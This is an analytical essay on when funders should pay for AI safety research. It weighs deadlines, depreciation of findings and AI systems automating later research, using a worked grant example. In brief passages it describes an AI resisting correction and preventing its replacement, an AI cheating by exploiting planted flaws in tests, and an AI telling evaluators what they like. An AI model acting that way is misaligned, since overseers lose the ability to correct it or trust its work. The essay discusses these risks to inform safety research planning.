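Multiplier suggests tracking the decisions that research could inform. Some of the important ones have probably already happened. Others will come shortly before or after the first AI systems that could cause human extinction, and if people survive that period, they will still have to decide how to use AI. Greenblatt endorsed a rough estimate of how the importance of these decisions is spread over time: 15 per cent before 2029, 25 per cent from 2029 to 2032, 20 per cent from 2033 to 2036 and 40 per cent after that. This spread is much later than his forecast for automated research.

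The post tests the idea on someone choosing between a policy job now and a two-year master's degree that would make each later year of work 40 per cent more useful. If transformative AI is certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two choices are equally good, because five years at 1.4 times the usefulness equal seven ordinary years. With a distribution of arrival dates, the degree is slightly better, and with Greenblatt's split of decisions, its advantage is clearer. The post then gives extra weight to short timelines, for reasons separate from lateness, which makes the job the better choice.

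The same change of deadline can reverse the funder's choice between one research-year today and three in 2034. With an assumed payoff lag of two years, research done now comes into use at the end of 2028, and research done in 2034 comes into use at the end of 2036. On Greenblatt's split, 85 per cent of the decisions, weighted by importance, are still to come at the end of 2028, and 40 per cent at the end of 2036. The date weight is 0.40 ÷ 0.85, or 0.47, so the three later research-years are worth 1.4 of today's.

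If the deadline is instead fully automated AI research, and Greenblatt's hazard rate stays at 15 per cent a year after March 2031, the survival probabilities are 71 per cent and 19.5 per cent. The date weight is then only 0.27. The three later research-years are together worth 0.8 of one done today, so the funder should pay the experienced researcher.

This second result could easily change, because hazard rates tend to fall after the early years. If the rate dropped to 10 per cent after March 2031, the weight would be 0.38 and the students would be the better option under both deadlines.

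No single event will suit every project. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He fears that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while it is still improving rapidly, and that the companies would then be unable to slow down. Research on preventing such a theft has to be in use before the theft could happen.

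Research on supervising automated researchers has to be ready by the time companies start to rely on them. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI agents would produce about a trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. A thousand people reading full-time would read about 100 million words in that time. If companies start working this way without reliable tools for condensing and checking the output, people will be unable to follow most of what the agents do.

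Other work has much longer before it arrives too late. A study of how governments should share the benefits of advanced AI could still matter years after AI automates research, as long as people still make the decisions. A funder who applied the hazard rate for automated research to this study would undervalue it, and one who applied the hazard rate for takeover to the supervision tools would overvalue them.

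### Is late research worth nothing?

The right deadline is the date after which research has no value, so late research is worthless by definition. In practice, funders often use the date when AI gains some capability instead, and research that misses that date may still do some good. Ord writes only that plans which pay off after transformative AI are likely to face significant disruption.

A funder can allow for this by giving late research a fraction *v* of the value it would have had in time. The survival probability S then becomes

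S + *v* × (1 − S).

A *v* of 0.25 makes little difference for Ord's book, raising the share of the value that remains from 80 to 85 per cent, but it makes a large difference for research that will probably be late. In the grant example with automated research as the deadline, the same *v* raises the date weight for 2034 from 0.27 to 0.50. A *v* of just 0.06 raises it to one third, where the two options are equal.

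*v* really is zero in one scenario, which Lermen calls an "unrecoverable alignment failure". In it, a highly capable AI system with the wrong goals resists correction and prevents anyone from replacing it. Developers can no longer go back to an earlier model, retrain the system or pause, so human research completed after that point cannot help.

If Christiano's two one-year estimates assume the same conditions, AI able to overthrow the government has not taken over by the end of the year in about 70 per cent of the cases where it exists by then. Some of those systems might take over soon afterwards, so 0.7 is a very generous upper limit for *v*. But zero would be too low for research that people could use quickly.

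Christiano also hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while AI is improving rapidly, since he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of success. Human research could still be useful at that stage, and AI systems might complete projects that people left unfinished. However, Lermen argues that the period between human-level and strongly superhuman systems could be very short. If it lasts six months, a test that developers can run within weeks could still help, but a project that takes two years to become useful would have to be well under way before the period began.

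## How research loses relevance before it is needed

Research can also come too early. A researcher who starts long before anyone needs the results may choose the wrong problem, because nobody can yet see what the dangerous AI systems will look like. Ord calls this nearsightedness. Even if the researcher solves the right problem, the work may lose value because developers start building AI in a way that the solution doesn't fit, which is called research depreciation. Both risks tend to grow with the time between doing research and needing it, so they can make a research-year worth more later than now.

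### Choosing the wrong problem

Ord made the case for waiting in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. He imagined someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the most serious risk, that a different part of AI mattered more, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Her choice was reasonable given what she knew, but she could have chosen better if she had done the same ten years of work later.

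Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later. Part of that difference came from later researchers having better tools, which is a separate reason to wait. The figure is a judgement, not the result of a model. It also assumes that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Ord based this on a survey of 174 experts, which gave a median date for roughly human-level AI of 2040 overall and 2050 among the leading AI researchers.

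The gap between doing research and needing it is now much shorter, even for Ord, who in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* puts transformative AI about a decade away. If research loses value tenfold over 25 to 35 years at a constant rate, it loses about 7 to 9 per cent a year. Research done ten years before it is needed would then keep 40 to 52 per cent of its value, and research done two years before would keep 83 to 88 per cent. Loss of relevance therefore matters little to a funder who expects the deadline within two or three years.

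The constant rate is a simplification, because nearsightedness depends on how much people will learn before the deadline, which varies from year to year. In 2014 hardly anyone expected the leading AI systems to be trained mainly to predict text. Today's researchers can run experiments on systems that already speed up AI research, so much of the uncertainty Ord had in mind is gone. But AI is also changing faster, and the next two years could bring more surprises than two years did then. For work aimed at the next few years, the reduced uncertainty probably matters more than the faster change. Similarly, Forethought thinks detailed plans based on techniques that are ready to use now are most valuable if timelines are short.

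Nearsightedness also reduces the value of some kinds of spending less than others. Ord pointed out that money, political influence and committed people can all be redirected to whatever turns out to matter. The students in the grant example are a resource of this kind because they will not choose their research topics until about 2034, whereas the experienced researcher has to choose one now.

### Sound results that stop applying

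The usual way to model depreciation is to assume that research loses the same percentage of its remaining value every year. The share of value left is then

*r* = e^(−*δ*(*T* − *t*)),

where *t* is the date of the research, *T* is the date when people need it, and *δ* is the yearly rate of depreciation. The half-life, the time it takes for half of the value to disappear, is 0.69 ÷ *δ*.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) model how fast funders should spend. They assume that research loses 3 per cent of its value a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 20 per cent. This implies a half-life of about 23 years, or about 69 years and 3.5 years at the ends of the interval. The rate covers results that people forget or lose as well as results that become less relevant. They expect influence over AI developers to fade much faster, at 25 per cent a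 year.

To roughly estimate the rate, they asked how much of the research on current language models would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. They guessed between 1 and 30 per cent. Under their formula, those guesses imply losses of about 12 and 3 per cent a year, although the post prints 12 per cent for both. The formula also wrongly spreads the loss over 38 years, when 2050 was only 28 years away. Over 28 years, the rates are about 16 and 4 per cent.

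| Yearly rate | Basis | Half-life | Left after 2 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 28 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Low end of the interval | 69 years | 98% | 90% | 76% |
| 3% | Central estimate | 23 years | 94% | 74% | 43% |
| 4% | 30% still useful in 2050 | 16 years | 92% | 65% | 30% |
| 16% | 1% still useful in 2050 | 4 years | 72% | 19% | 1% |
| 20% | High end of the interval | 3.5 years | 67% | 14% | 0.4% |

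At the central estimate, 43 per cent of today's research would still be useful after 28 years, which is more than the upper end of their guess for language-model research. The two figures could be consistent, because some safety research isn't about language models and may stay useful for longer. But all of these numbers are too rough to rely on heavily. Cook made the estimates, and Corlouer does not necessarily endorse them. Cook says he thought about each one for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

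The effect on the date weight depends on how predictable the deadline is. Suppose everyone knew that developers would need certain results at the end of 2036. If research lost value at 3 per cent a year, work done now would keep 74 per cent of its value by then, and work done at the end of 2034 would keep 94 per cent. The date weight for 2034 would be 0.94 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.27. At 20 per cent a year, the weight would be about 5.

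With a constant hazard rate, this advantage disappears. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2034, a researcher who starts then faces the same expected wait as one who starts today. Both lose the same share of their work's value to depreciation, so it cancels out of the date weight. Under a forecast like Ord's, in which the hazard rate falls after 2038, depreciation would count against waiting until 2038, because someone who started then, with transformative AI still not here, could expect a longer wait than someone who starts now. Depreciation therefore favours later work only when the expected wait gets shorter as time passes.

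### What became of older safety research

Learning from human preferences is the best-known line of safety research to have outlasted the systems it began with. In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Paul Christiano showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program and asked which was better. A separate model learned to predict their choices, and the system learned to do whatever that model scored highly. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*, an undated blog post, describes this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as crucial to making language models useful five years later.

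The second model is now called a reward model and has its own research literature, which *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes as evolving quickly. The depreciation formula cannot describe this history because it only allows value to fall, and the method became far more relevant when AI changed.

The method stayed useful much longer than the models people trained with it. A reward model trained on clips of simulated robots cannot judge an essay. Even among language models, trained models go out of date quickly. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) reports that Singh, Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to judge the output of today's language models do poorly on the output of later ones.

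RLHF may still have been less valuable as early research than its later success suggests. In a passage quoted in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, Christiano wrote that it was increasingly certain others would have developed RLHF anyway. Ord lists this among the ways effort can be wasted. If others would have developed the method two years later, the early work gained two years, and safety researchers disagree about whether even that was good. Conjecture objects that small advances in AI capabilities may bring dangerous systems much closer.

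Adversarial robustness has a more mixed record. In 2013 researchers showed that a classifier can mislabel an image after changes too small for a person to notice. Much of the later work rated a defence by how much an attacker could alter each pixel without fooling the classifier. This measure has no direct equivalent for a chatbot, whose users can type anything they like. The general idea of searching for inputs that defeat a system's training does carry over, since people look for prompts that get around a chatbot's refusals. Still, by 2023 the Center for AI Safety's modellers rated a year of work on adversarial robustness as only a tenth as valuable as a year of work on trojans.

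The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent much of the 2010s on the mathematics of idealised agents. It asked, for example, how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. A theorem about this stays true however developers build AI, so it hardly depreciates. The danger is nearsightedness, since the theorem may answer a question that never comes up in practice. Few, if any, AI systems in use in 2026 seem to rely on this work for their safety. In 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. That reason concerns the deadline, so the decision doesn't settle whether the mathematics is valuable.

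Three cases are far too few to estimate how quickly research loses relevance, and RLHF is famous because it lasted. A fair test would be to list every safety project under way in, say, 2017 and count how many are still in use.

### How fast machine learning research ages

Citations are a broader measure because they show how old the work is that researchers build on. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) examined about 300,000 papers from 15 scientific fields. In the AI fields, the average age of a cited paper fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. In natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models, it fell from 10.9 to 6.2 years. In data structures and algorithms, a much more mathematical field, it rose from 13.0 to 14.2 years.

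*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) found that about 62 per cent of the papers cited in NLP were from the previous five years and about 17 per cent were more than ten years old. If papers lose value exponentially and citations track that value, both figures imply a depreciation rate of 18 or 19 per cent a year, close to the top of Cook and Corlouer's interval. Research on reward modelling seems to lose value even faster. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* reports that 62.2 per cent of citations in that literature go to papers less than two years old.

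However, citations can also concentrate on recent papers because a field is growing, even if older papers lose no value. Suppose every paper stayed useful forever, the number of new papers grew by about a fifth each year, and authors chose what to cite at random. About 62 per cent of their citations would still go to the last five years, because most papers would be recent. NLP has grown faster than that by at least one measure. Yearly NLP submissions to the preprint server that Nguyen and Eger studied rose almost 32-fold between 2013 and 2022.

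Growth in the number of papers may not explain why citations have been getting younger. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) found in *Citation Amnesia* that the age of NLP citations had fallen 12.8 per cent from its peak, or 10.4 per cent after adjusting for the number of papers. The remaining fall need not be depreciation. Nguyen and Eger think that knowledge goes out of date quickly in fast-moving fields, but Wahle and colleagues suggest other causes, such as reviewers who favour recent references and preprint servers that make new papers available immediately. They also point out that a paper's value need not fall with age, since people still build on Newton's laws.

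Trišović measured how quickly AI models drop out of research use by tracking 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cite them. The study defined a model's lifespan as the time its use in research stays above half of its peak. Lifespan fell by 23 per cent with each later year of release. Models released in 2019 reached their peak after about four years, compared with about a year and a half for those released in 2023.

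Published tests often lag behind this turnover. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Of those that appeared in 2026 and tested a model with an identifiable successor, 97 per cent came out after the successor's release. Faster peer review would not solve this, because among the journal articles that appeared after a successor's release, four in five reached the journal when the successor was already out.

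Gabashvili stresses that a newer model doesn't make a finding about an older one false. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, makes a similar distinction. A 500-day-old study can still be the best account of what it tested, while a 20-day-old benchmark can mislead if its authors leave out how they ran the model or draw conclusions about "AI" in general.

A description of the latest system now seems to stay current for a year or two at most, but these measurements provide very little evidence about *δ*, the rate at which safety research stops being useful. To estimate *δ*, someone would have to repeat old experiments on new systems and count how many of the results still held. The work on trained judges comes close to this, but it covers only one kind of result.

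### Which research survives a change of paradigm

Some safety research may remain useful even if developers completely change how they build AI. The modellers who used the 20 per cent discount rate think this is true of benchmarks and other evaluations. They also expect much of the current work on honesty, transparency and dangerous abilities to apply to later systems based on language models. Tests are likely to stay useful longer than methods that depend on a system's inner workings. For example, a test of whether a system lies to its users needs only questions and answers, so researchers can give it to any system that reads and writes.

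*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* draws the opposite conclusion, that new results quickly make benchmarks irrelevant. Its evidence, the age of citations, is too indirect to settle the matter. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* gives a better reason to doubt that benchmarks stay relevant. Its author considers a test in which developers plant security flaws in coding problems and watch whether an AI system exploits them to cheat. People can only plant flaws they can think of, so the test would miss cheating by a system much more capable than they are. The author concludes that nobody should try to write one fixed benchmark for all future systems, and that a process for creating new benchmarks would be the lasting contribution.

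Other kinds of research also have parts that lose relevance at different rates. The question whether a system cheats will matter for as long as people rely on AI, the technique of planting flaws may last for several generations of systems, and the particular flaws could be useless within a year. A funder could reasonably assume that the question loses value at a continuous rate of about 1 per cent a year and the flaws at 20 per cent or more. If the research is needed in ten years, the question would keep about 90 per cent of its value and the flaws at most 14 per cent.

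Christiano has been much more pessimistic about the value of early work. In a 2023 comment on Conjecture's post, he wrote that most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe. He expected people to put more effort into safety as the danger became more immediate, and the research to become far more useful. He also thought it fairly likely that he would one day conclude that really good safety work began only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks directly.

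He added that the average gap was smaller than tenfold, so some early research could stay useful. If four fifths of early projects are worth a tenth as much as late ones, and the rest are worth just as much, the average early research-year is worth 0.28 of a late one, a gap of less than fourfold. A funder who can identify the durable projects in advance loses nothing by funding them early.

Christiano's comparison depends on how close the danger is, and he now gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence will exist within a year. If it could come that soon, research done today is already close to catastrophe, and the tenfold advantage may apply to research done in 2027. Someone who thinks the danger is more than a decade away would expect the most valuable years to come later, and could use the same argument to prefer the students.

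## When AI systems do most of the later research

Obviation happens when a later and much larger body of work makes earlier research unnecessary, even if that research is still correct and relevant. For example, if people spend 100 research-years on how countries should share the resources of space, and AI systems then put the equivalent of 10,000 research-years into the same question before anyone has to decide, the early work will probably make very little difference.

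### The case for postponing

Researchers at Forethought have built an approach to AI strategy around this possibility. AI strategy is research on what companies, governments and others should do as AI advances, and it has far more open questions than people to work on them. The researchers expect AI to hugely expand the capacity for this work at some point. A contribution made today could then be worth tens or hundreds of times less, unless it helps someone before that point or makes the research done by AI come sooner or turn out better. The researchers conclude that people should concentrate on decisions that cannot wait.

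They define the early period as ending a month or two after strategic research capacity reaches 100 times today's level. The extra month or two gives the new capacity time to produce something. They guess that the period will last roughly five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15.

A hundredfold increase in five years means multiplying by about 2.5 each year, which people alone could not manage. The number of technical safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025. At that pace, strategy research would take 20 years to grow a hundredfold. It would only triple in five years, so AI would have to make each researcher about 30 times as productive to reach a hundredfold increase.

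Forethought would postpone questions such as how to divide up galaxies and enforce the division, which laws should govern life alongside superintelligent agents, and exactly what goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal instead of sabotaging its developers. It would also postpone much of the work on aligning superintelligence, although its researchers accept that some worldviews would justify doing that work now. More urgent questions include whether AI could seek power dangerously before it is superintelligent, which checks on power will stop working as AI takes over people's jobs, and which kinds of research to automate early.

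They apply the test to individual questions, not whole fields. In AI welfare, for example, they would postpone working out how companies should respond to different kinds of self-reports from AI systems, but would still ask now which early decisions will be hard to reverse. Even a postponed question should get a little work now, in case postponing it was a mistake.

Strategy research suits this approach unusually well because it is almost entirely thinking. One reader pointed out that defences against engineered diseases are different, since someone has to build and install them. A hundred times more research capacity would not make factories a hundred times faster. Coalitions also take time to form, and people may be slow to trust advice from AI systems even when it is good.

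### The arithmetic of obviation

Ord wrote the main reply to Forethought's argument. He accepted it for any topic that is certain to receive more than 100 times as much work before anyone needs the answer. In practice nobody can be certain, so he worked out how much value the research keeps when obviation is only a possibility. If *p* is the chance of obviation, and *k* is the fraction of its value that the early work keeps if obviation happens, then

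share of value left = (1 − *p*) + *k* × *p*.

Under logarithmic returns, 100 times as much total work cuts the value of one more research-year to a hundredth, so *k* is 0.01. Research done now then keeps 50.5 per cent of its value if the chance of obviation is 50 per cent, and about 11 per cent if the chance is 90 per cent.

Ord thinks that halving the value of late-stage work should often leave a researcher's plans unchanged. People differ greatly in what they are good at, so someone's best project on a late-stage topic can easily be more than twice as good as their best project on an early one. A tenfold cut is much harder to make up for.

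By the same arithmetic, if returns are logarithmic and topics are equally important, each topic should get total effort in proportion to the chance that AI will *not* obviate it. Compared with a topic that has no chance of obviation, one with a 50 per cent chance should get half as much effort, and one with a 90 per cent chance should get a tenth. A field of 600 people with one topic of each kind would split them about 375, 188 and 37. Ord thinks this supports more late-stage work than Forethought's small hedge, especially on topics that are more important or easier to make progress on.

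His calculation assumes that AI supplies either an overwhelming amount of work or none worth counting, and he was unsure how best to relax this. One way is to average over several possible amounts. Suppose total work on a topic is equally likely to stay the same, grow tenfold or grow a hundredfold. An extra research-year now is worth 1, 0.1 or 0.01 in those cases, which averages 0.37. A funder who divided by the average growth, 37-fold, would get less than 0.03. This is a serious underestimate because most of the value comes from the case where AI adds nothing.

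### Planning for the worlds without AI help

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who derived logarithmic returns in his 2015 paper, answered for Forethought. He agreed with the mathematics but thought treating obviation as a discount on a topic could mislead people. If work on a late-stage question matters only in worlds where AI help fails to come in time, researchers should plan explicitly for those worlds, which may be very different from the average future. For instance, AI might be good at engineering and bad at philosophy, or a crisis might arrive earlier than expected.

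Ord agreed that this was technically correct. A researcher can often do it by working as though no AI advice will be available. Ord found it harder to apply when choosing between topics, and was not sure it would change the answer.

The answer changes if worlds with and without timely AI help differ in leverage, the difference that a unit of effort makes. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of obviation, but effort does three times as much good in the other 10 per cent of worlds. Present work then keeps about 31 per cent of its value instead of 11. Cotton-Barratt expects worlds without timely AI help to go significantly worse, but was unsure whether that would make effort there more useful or hopeless. He added that some of the best work might bring about timely help in a world that would otherwise lack it.

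They also disagreed about whether anyone could reasonably be 90 per cent confident that later AI systems would make a piece of present research unnecessary. Ord thought this possible for some topics but not many. People outside AI companies might lack access to the best systems. They might also need an analysis well before the decision it concerns, so that others have time to absorb it. And AI systems might improve much faster at engineering than at philosophy.

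Cotton-Barratt replied that some future decisions will become possible only after enormous progress in many areas. He thought it would be risky to assume that AI will do useful work on a question as soon as it can, but much safer to assume that it will have done so by the time the work is very easy. He compared this to people predicting, before the industrial revolution, that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space by the time anyone reached the moon.

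The 90 per cent figure looks modest for the question of how to divide up galaxies, but each of Ord's reasons for doubt applies to a decision that an AI company might face while its systems are automating their own development.

### How much research AI systems already do

By the end of 2026, AI systems were already leading some research projects. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, that its AI model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

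The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes Anthropic's method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

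This is a company's estimate of its own work, with its own model as judge, and it covers all AI research and development, not just safety research. The share of tasks is also different from the speed-up. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is therefore more useful here. However, it concerns how fast the company's models are improving at "well specified tasks" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and much safety research begins with a concern that nobody has yet managed to specify. In a companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had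 in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but they agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Safety research also provides direct evidence. In spring 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which copies of Claude worked on a standard alignment problem, how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. A method is scored by how much it closes the gap between the weak teacher's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in a week, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Nine copies of Claude then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings for five more days, and closed 97 per cent. They used about 800 hours of agent time and $18,000.

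At 2,000 hours to a research-year, that is 0.4 of a research-year, or $45,000 per research-year. The Center for AI Safety assumed $500,000 for a year of a very talented scientist's time. But the agents put in about ten times as many hours as the two people, so the result does not show that an hour of Claude's time was worth more than an hour of a person's.

The result generalised less well than one would expect from the headline number. The agents' best method closed 94 per cent of the gap on a new set of mathematics problems but only 47 per cent on coding problems. Anthropic also tried the method on one of its production models and found no statistically significant improvement. It had deliberately picked a problem with a single score to raise, and most alignment problems have no such score.

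Research without such a score depends on judgement about what to do next, and AI has been improving at that too. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and tested Claude's choice of next step. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. AI has also become much better at reproducing other people's results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives an AI system the code and data behind a published paper and tests whether it can confirm the results. Systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later.

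### Which research speeds up first

If AI speeds up all research equally, safety researchers keep pace with the people making AI more capable. One forecaster on an alignment forum expects most capabilities research to reach a tenfold speed-up, or ten years' progress in one year, before safety research does. The forecaster scored ten research areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how long the tasks are and how easily researchers can tell success from failure, and took a weighted average for each area. A higher average means AI should speed the area up sooner.

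| Research area | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Software that lets AI models act as agents | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Generating and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Improving models after initial training | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control (limiting harm from untrusted models) | Safety | 5.78 |
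| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
| Better algorithms for initial training | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Supervising systems more capable than people | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. The forecaster spent about a week on this and combined personal judgements with ratings from three AI models, so the second decimal place isn't meaningful. The scores also only rank the areas and don't give dates for them.

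Almost all of the gap between the two averages comes from the quality of feedback. Capabilities researchers can usually measure whether a change worked, while safety researchers often cannot. On the other hand, safety research depends less on scarce computing power, so extra AI labour should help it more. The forecaster gave the two factors the same weight. Computing power would need more than twice that weight to make the averages equal, which is possible but would be a big change.

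Whether AI speeds up capabilities research or alignment research first could matter a great deal. In one of the forecaster's scenarios, capabilities research reaches a tenfold speed-up in 2030 and alignment research only in 2032. In those two years, capabilities research would make as much progress as it would in 20 years at today's pace. One suggested remedy is for companies to use each new model only for safety research for its first month. At a tenfold speed-up, that month would produce as much safety research as ten months at today's pace.

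A forum post from May 2026 seriously challenged the low score for alignment theory. Its author predicted that by early 2027 an AI model would be better than almost any human expert at proving well-specified mathematical statements. The author argued that AI was improving faster at mathematics than at AI research, so for a time people's ability to prove things about AI systems could improve faster than the systems did. The author also thought that almost nobody was building the tools to turn $100 million of computing into useful safety mathematics.

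In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026) tentatively estimated in March that the automation of well-specified mathematics would lag behind that of experimental work by about 6 to 12 months. He based this on test scores. The best models solved about half of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and did about as well on a test of software engineering. He took this to mean that well-specified mathematics was roughly as hard for AI as open-ended engineering. But the best score on FrontierMath's fourth tier, which has research-level problems, had risen from about 10 to 37.5 per cent in a few months, so the lag he estimated may not have lasted long.

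Faster proofs help only if researchers know what to prove. One critic of the May post said that there were basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with advanced AI. The author replied that faster proofs would still speed up the search for good definitions, because researchers could quickly test what each definition implied. This seems right for areas that are already partly mathematical, such as breaking a neural network into its component circuits, but it is much less convincing for questions like what it would mean for an AI system to have good values. Better theory could also speed up capabilities, for example by suggesting more efficient ways to train models.

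Africa's own ranking orders research tasks by how soon he expected AI to do them. He expected AI to take over almost all well-specified technical work, such as running an experiment from a written plan, within 6 to 12 months. He expected slower progress in turning vague worries into precise questions, with AI making researchers about twice as productive and no sudden jump for at least 18 months. He thought that deciding which research was worth doing would come last. He concluded that funders should stop paying for people to carry out experiments and invest heavily in researchers with good judgement. For the funder in the grant example, this favours the experienced researcher now. It also suggests the students will need training in choosing problems more than in writing code.

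### Judging research that AI systems write

A large amount of new research can make earlier work unnecessary only if people can tell which of the new results are right. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. They can check some work by seeing whether a number goes up. Most science relies on experiments, which are slower but have a good record. In conceptual research, such as an argument about how a superintelligent system would behave, people can mostly only think hard about whether the claims are true.

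Carlsmith is optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, which he regards as much like other science. He worries more about conceptual alignment research, partly because human experts still disagree about which existing work is good. Readers can also usually assume that a human author is honestly trying to be right, whereas an AI system may have learned in training to produce whatever its evaluators like, even if it has no hidden goals.

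A commenter on his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* thinks this gives capabilities research a permanent advantage, because companies can ultimately measure their progress by revenue and can try again after a failure. Alignment researchers have only their own fallible judgement to rely on, and may not get another attempt.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for the UK AI Security Institute in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that automated research could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. Developers might then release a misaligned system in good faith. The problem is that alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which are hard to supervise properly.

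This limits obviation. Suppose that checking a conceptual project takes a tenth of the researcher time that the whole project takes today, and AI systems do everything else instantly. The same researchers could then finish ten times as many projects, but adding more AI labour would not increase that number unless checking also became faster. Under logarithmic returns, a tenfold increase in useful work leaves an earlier contribution with a tenth of its value.

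Carlsmith proposes starting with work that people can check. Automated experimental researchers could do an enormous amount of it, including research on how to evaluate conceptual arguments. This plan is reasonable if there is time to do that work first and the conceptual work afterwards, but he takes seriously the danger that there won't be. Conceptual questions that companies must settle soon after automation begins are therefore poor ones to postpone.

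### Delays before the help arrives

Even very capable AI researchers will take time to fit into real projects. Greenblatt has offered what he calls a quite optimistic estimate for safety work, in which AI might make research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast the next. Those two years would contain 13 years of ordinary progress, or 11 extra. He thinks the field might lose half of that benefit to slow integration, the burden of working safely and the difficulty of speeding up safety research in particular. That leaves about six extra years.

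Six years is a lot for a field this young, but it is far less work than in Forethought's argument. If the deadline is four years away, and the field gets two ordinary years followed by Greenblatt's two faster ones, it would do about ten years' worth of work instead of four. Under logarithmic returns, and ignoring everything done before now, an extra research-year would be worth 40 per cent as much as it would have been without AI. Counting past work would make the loss smaller.

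The gap between this and a hundredfold increase comes mostly from the length of the period. If AI systems become able to do all safety research and people then have several years before the deadline, AI will probably make today's work on most topics unnecessary. If the deadline comes within a year or two, AI will only have given the research a useful boost. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow its work on capabilities so that safety measures can catch up. Such a slowdown would lengthen the period and so make more of today's late-stage work unnecessary.

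Safety researchers can reduce the delays by building the necessary tools before the best systems arrive. They can also reorder their projects. One suggestion is to write detailed plans for large engineering projects now and let AI agents carry them out later. A team that would spend seven months on a large project today might instead finish ten small projects in six months and then the large one in two. On those numbers, a month of engineering done six months from now is worth 3.5 months done today, while planning gains much less from waiting.

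### The value of a human research-year after automation

AI can raise or lower the date weight of a later research-year, depending on whether it assists researchers or replaces them. In Greenblatt's scenario, after losing half of the benefit, the field makes 2 years' progress in the first faster year and 5.5 years' progress in the second. If AI does this by making each person more productive, a research-year done in the second faster year has a date weight of 5.5. If AI systems instead do the extra work themselves, one more person adds only an ordinary year's work.

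Once AI systems supply 100 times as much research as people do, an ordinary year of human research is worth very little on any question still open. A researcher paid today can avoid this by choosing a question that someone must answer before then, but a student who starts after automation can't.

For the grant, suppose that today's researcher does work on such an urgent question, and set aside every other force. If *p* is the chance that AI has largely replaced human researchers by 2034, and tools otherwise make each researcher *m* times as productive as today, then

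date weight for 2034 = *m* × (1 − *p*) + 0.01 × *p*.

The three research-years in 2034 are worth more than the one today when this weight is above one third. If tools add nothing, *p* must be below about 67 per cent. If tools double a researcher's output, the limit rises to 84 per cent, and if they increase it fivefold, to 94 per cent. So a funder could think it quite likely that the students will have no useful research left to do, and still choose them because of how much they would achieve if there is some left.

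That result depends on the students' work still arriving in time. In many of the worlds where people are still doing research in 2034, AI has advanced slowly and the deadline is probably later too, which helps the students. In others, a treaty or a disaster has stopped the most advanced development, and the tools may be no better than they were at that point.

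## Early work that multiplies later work

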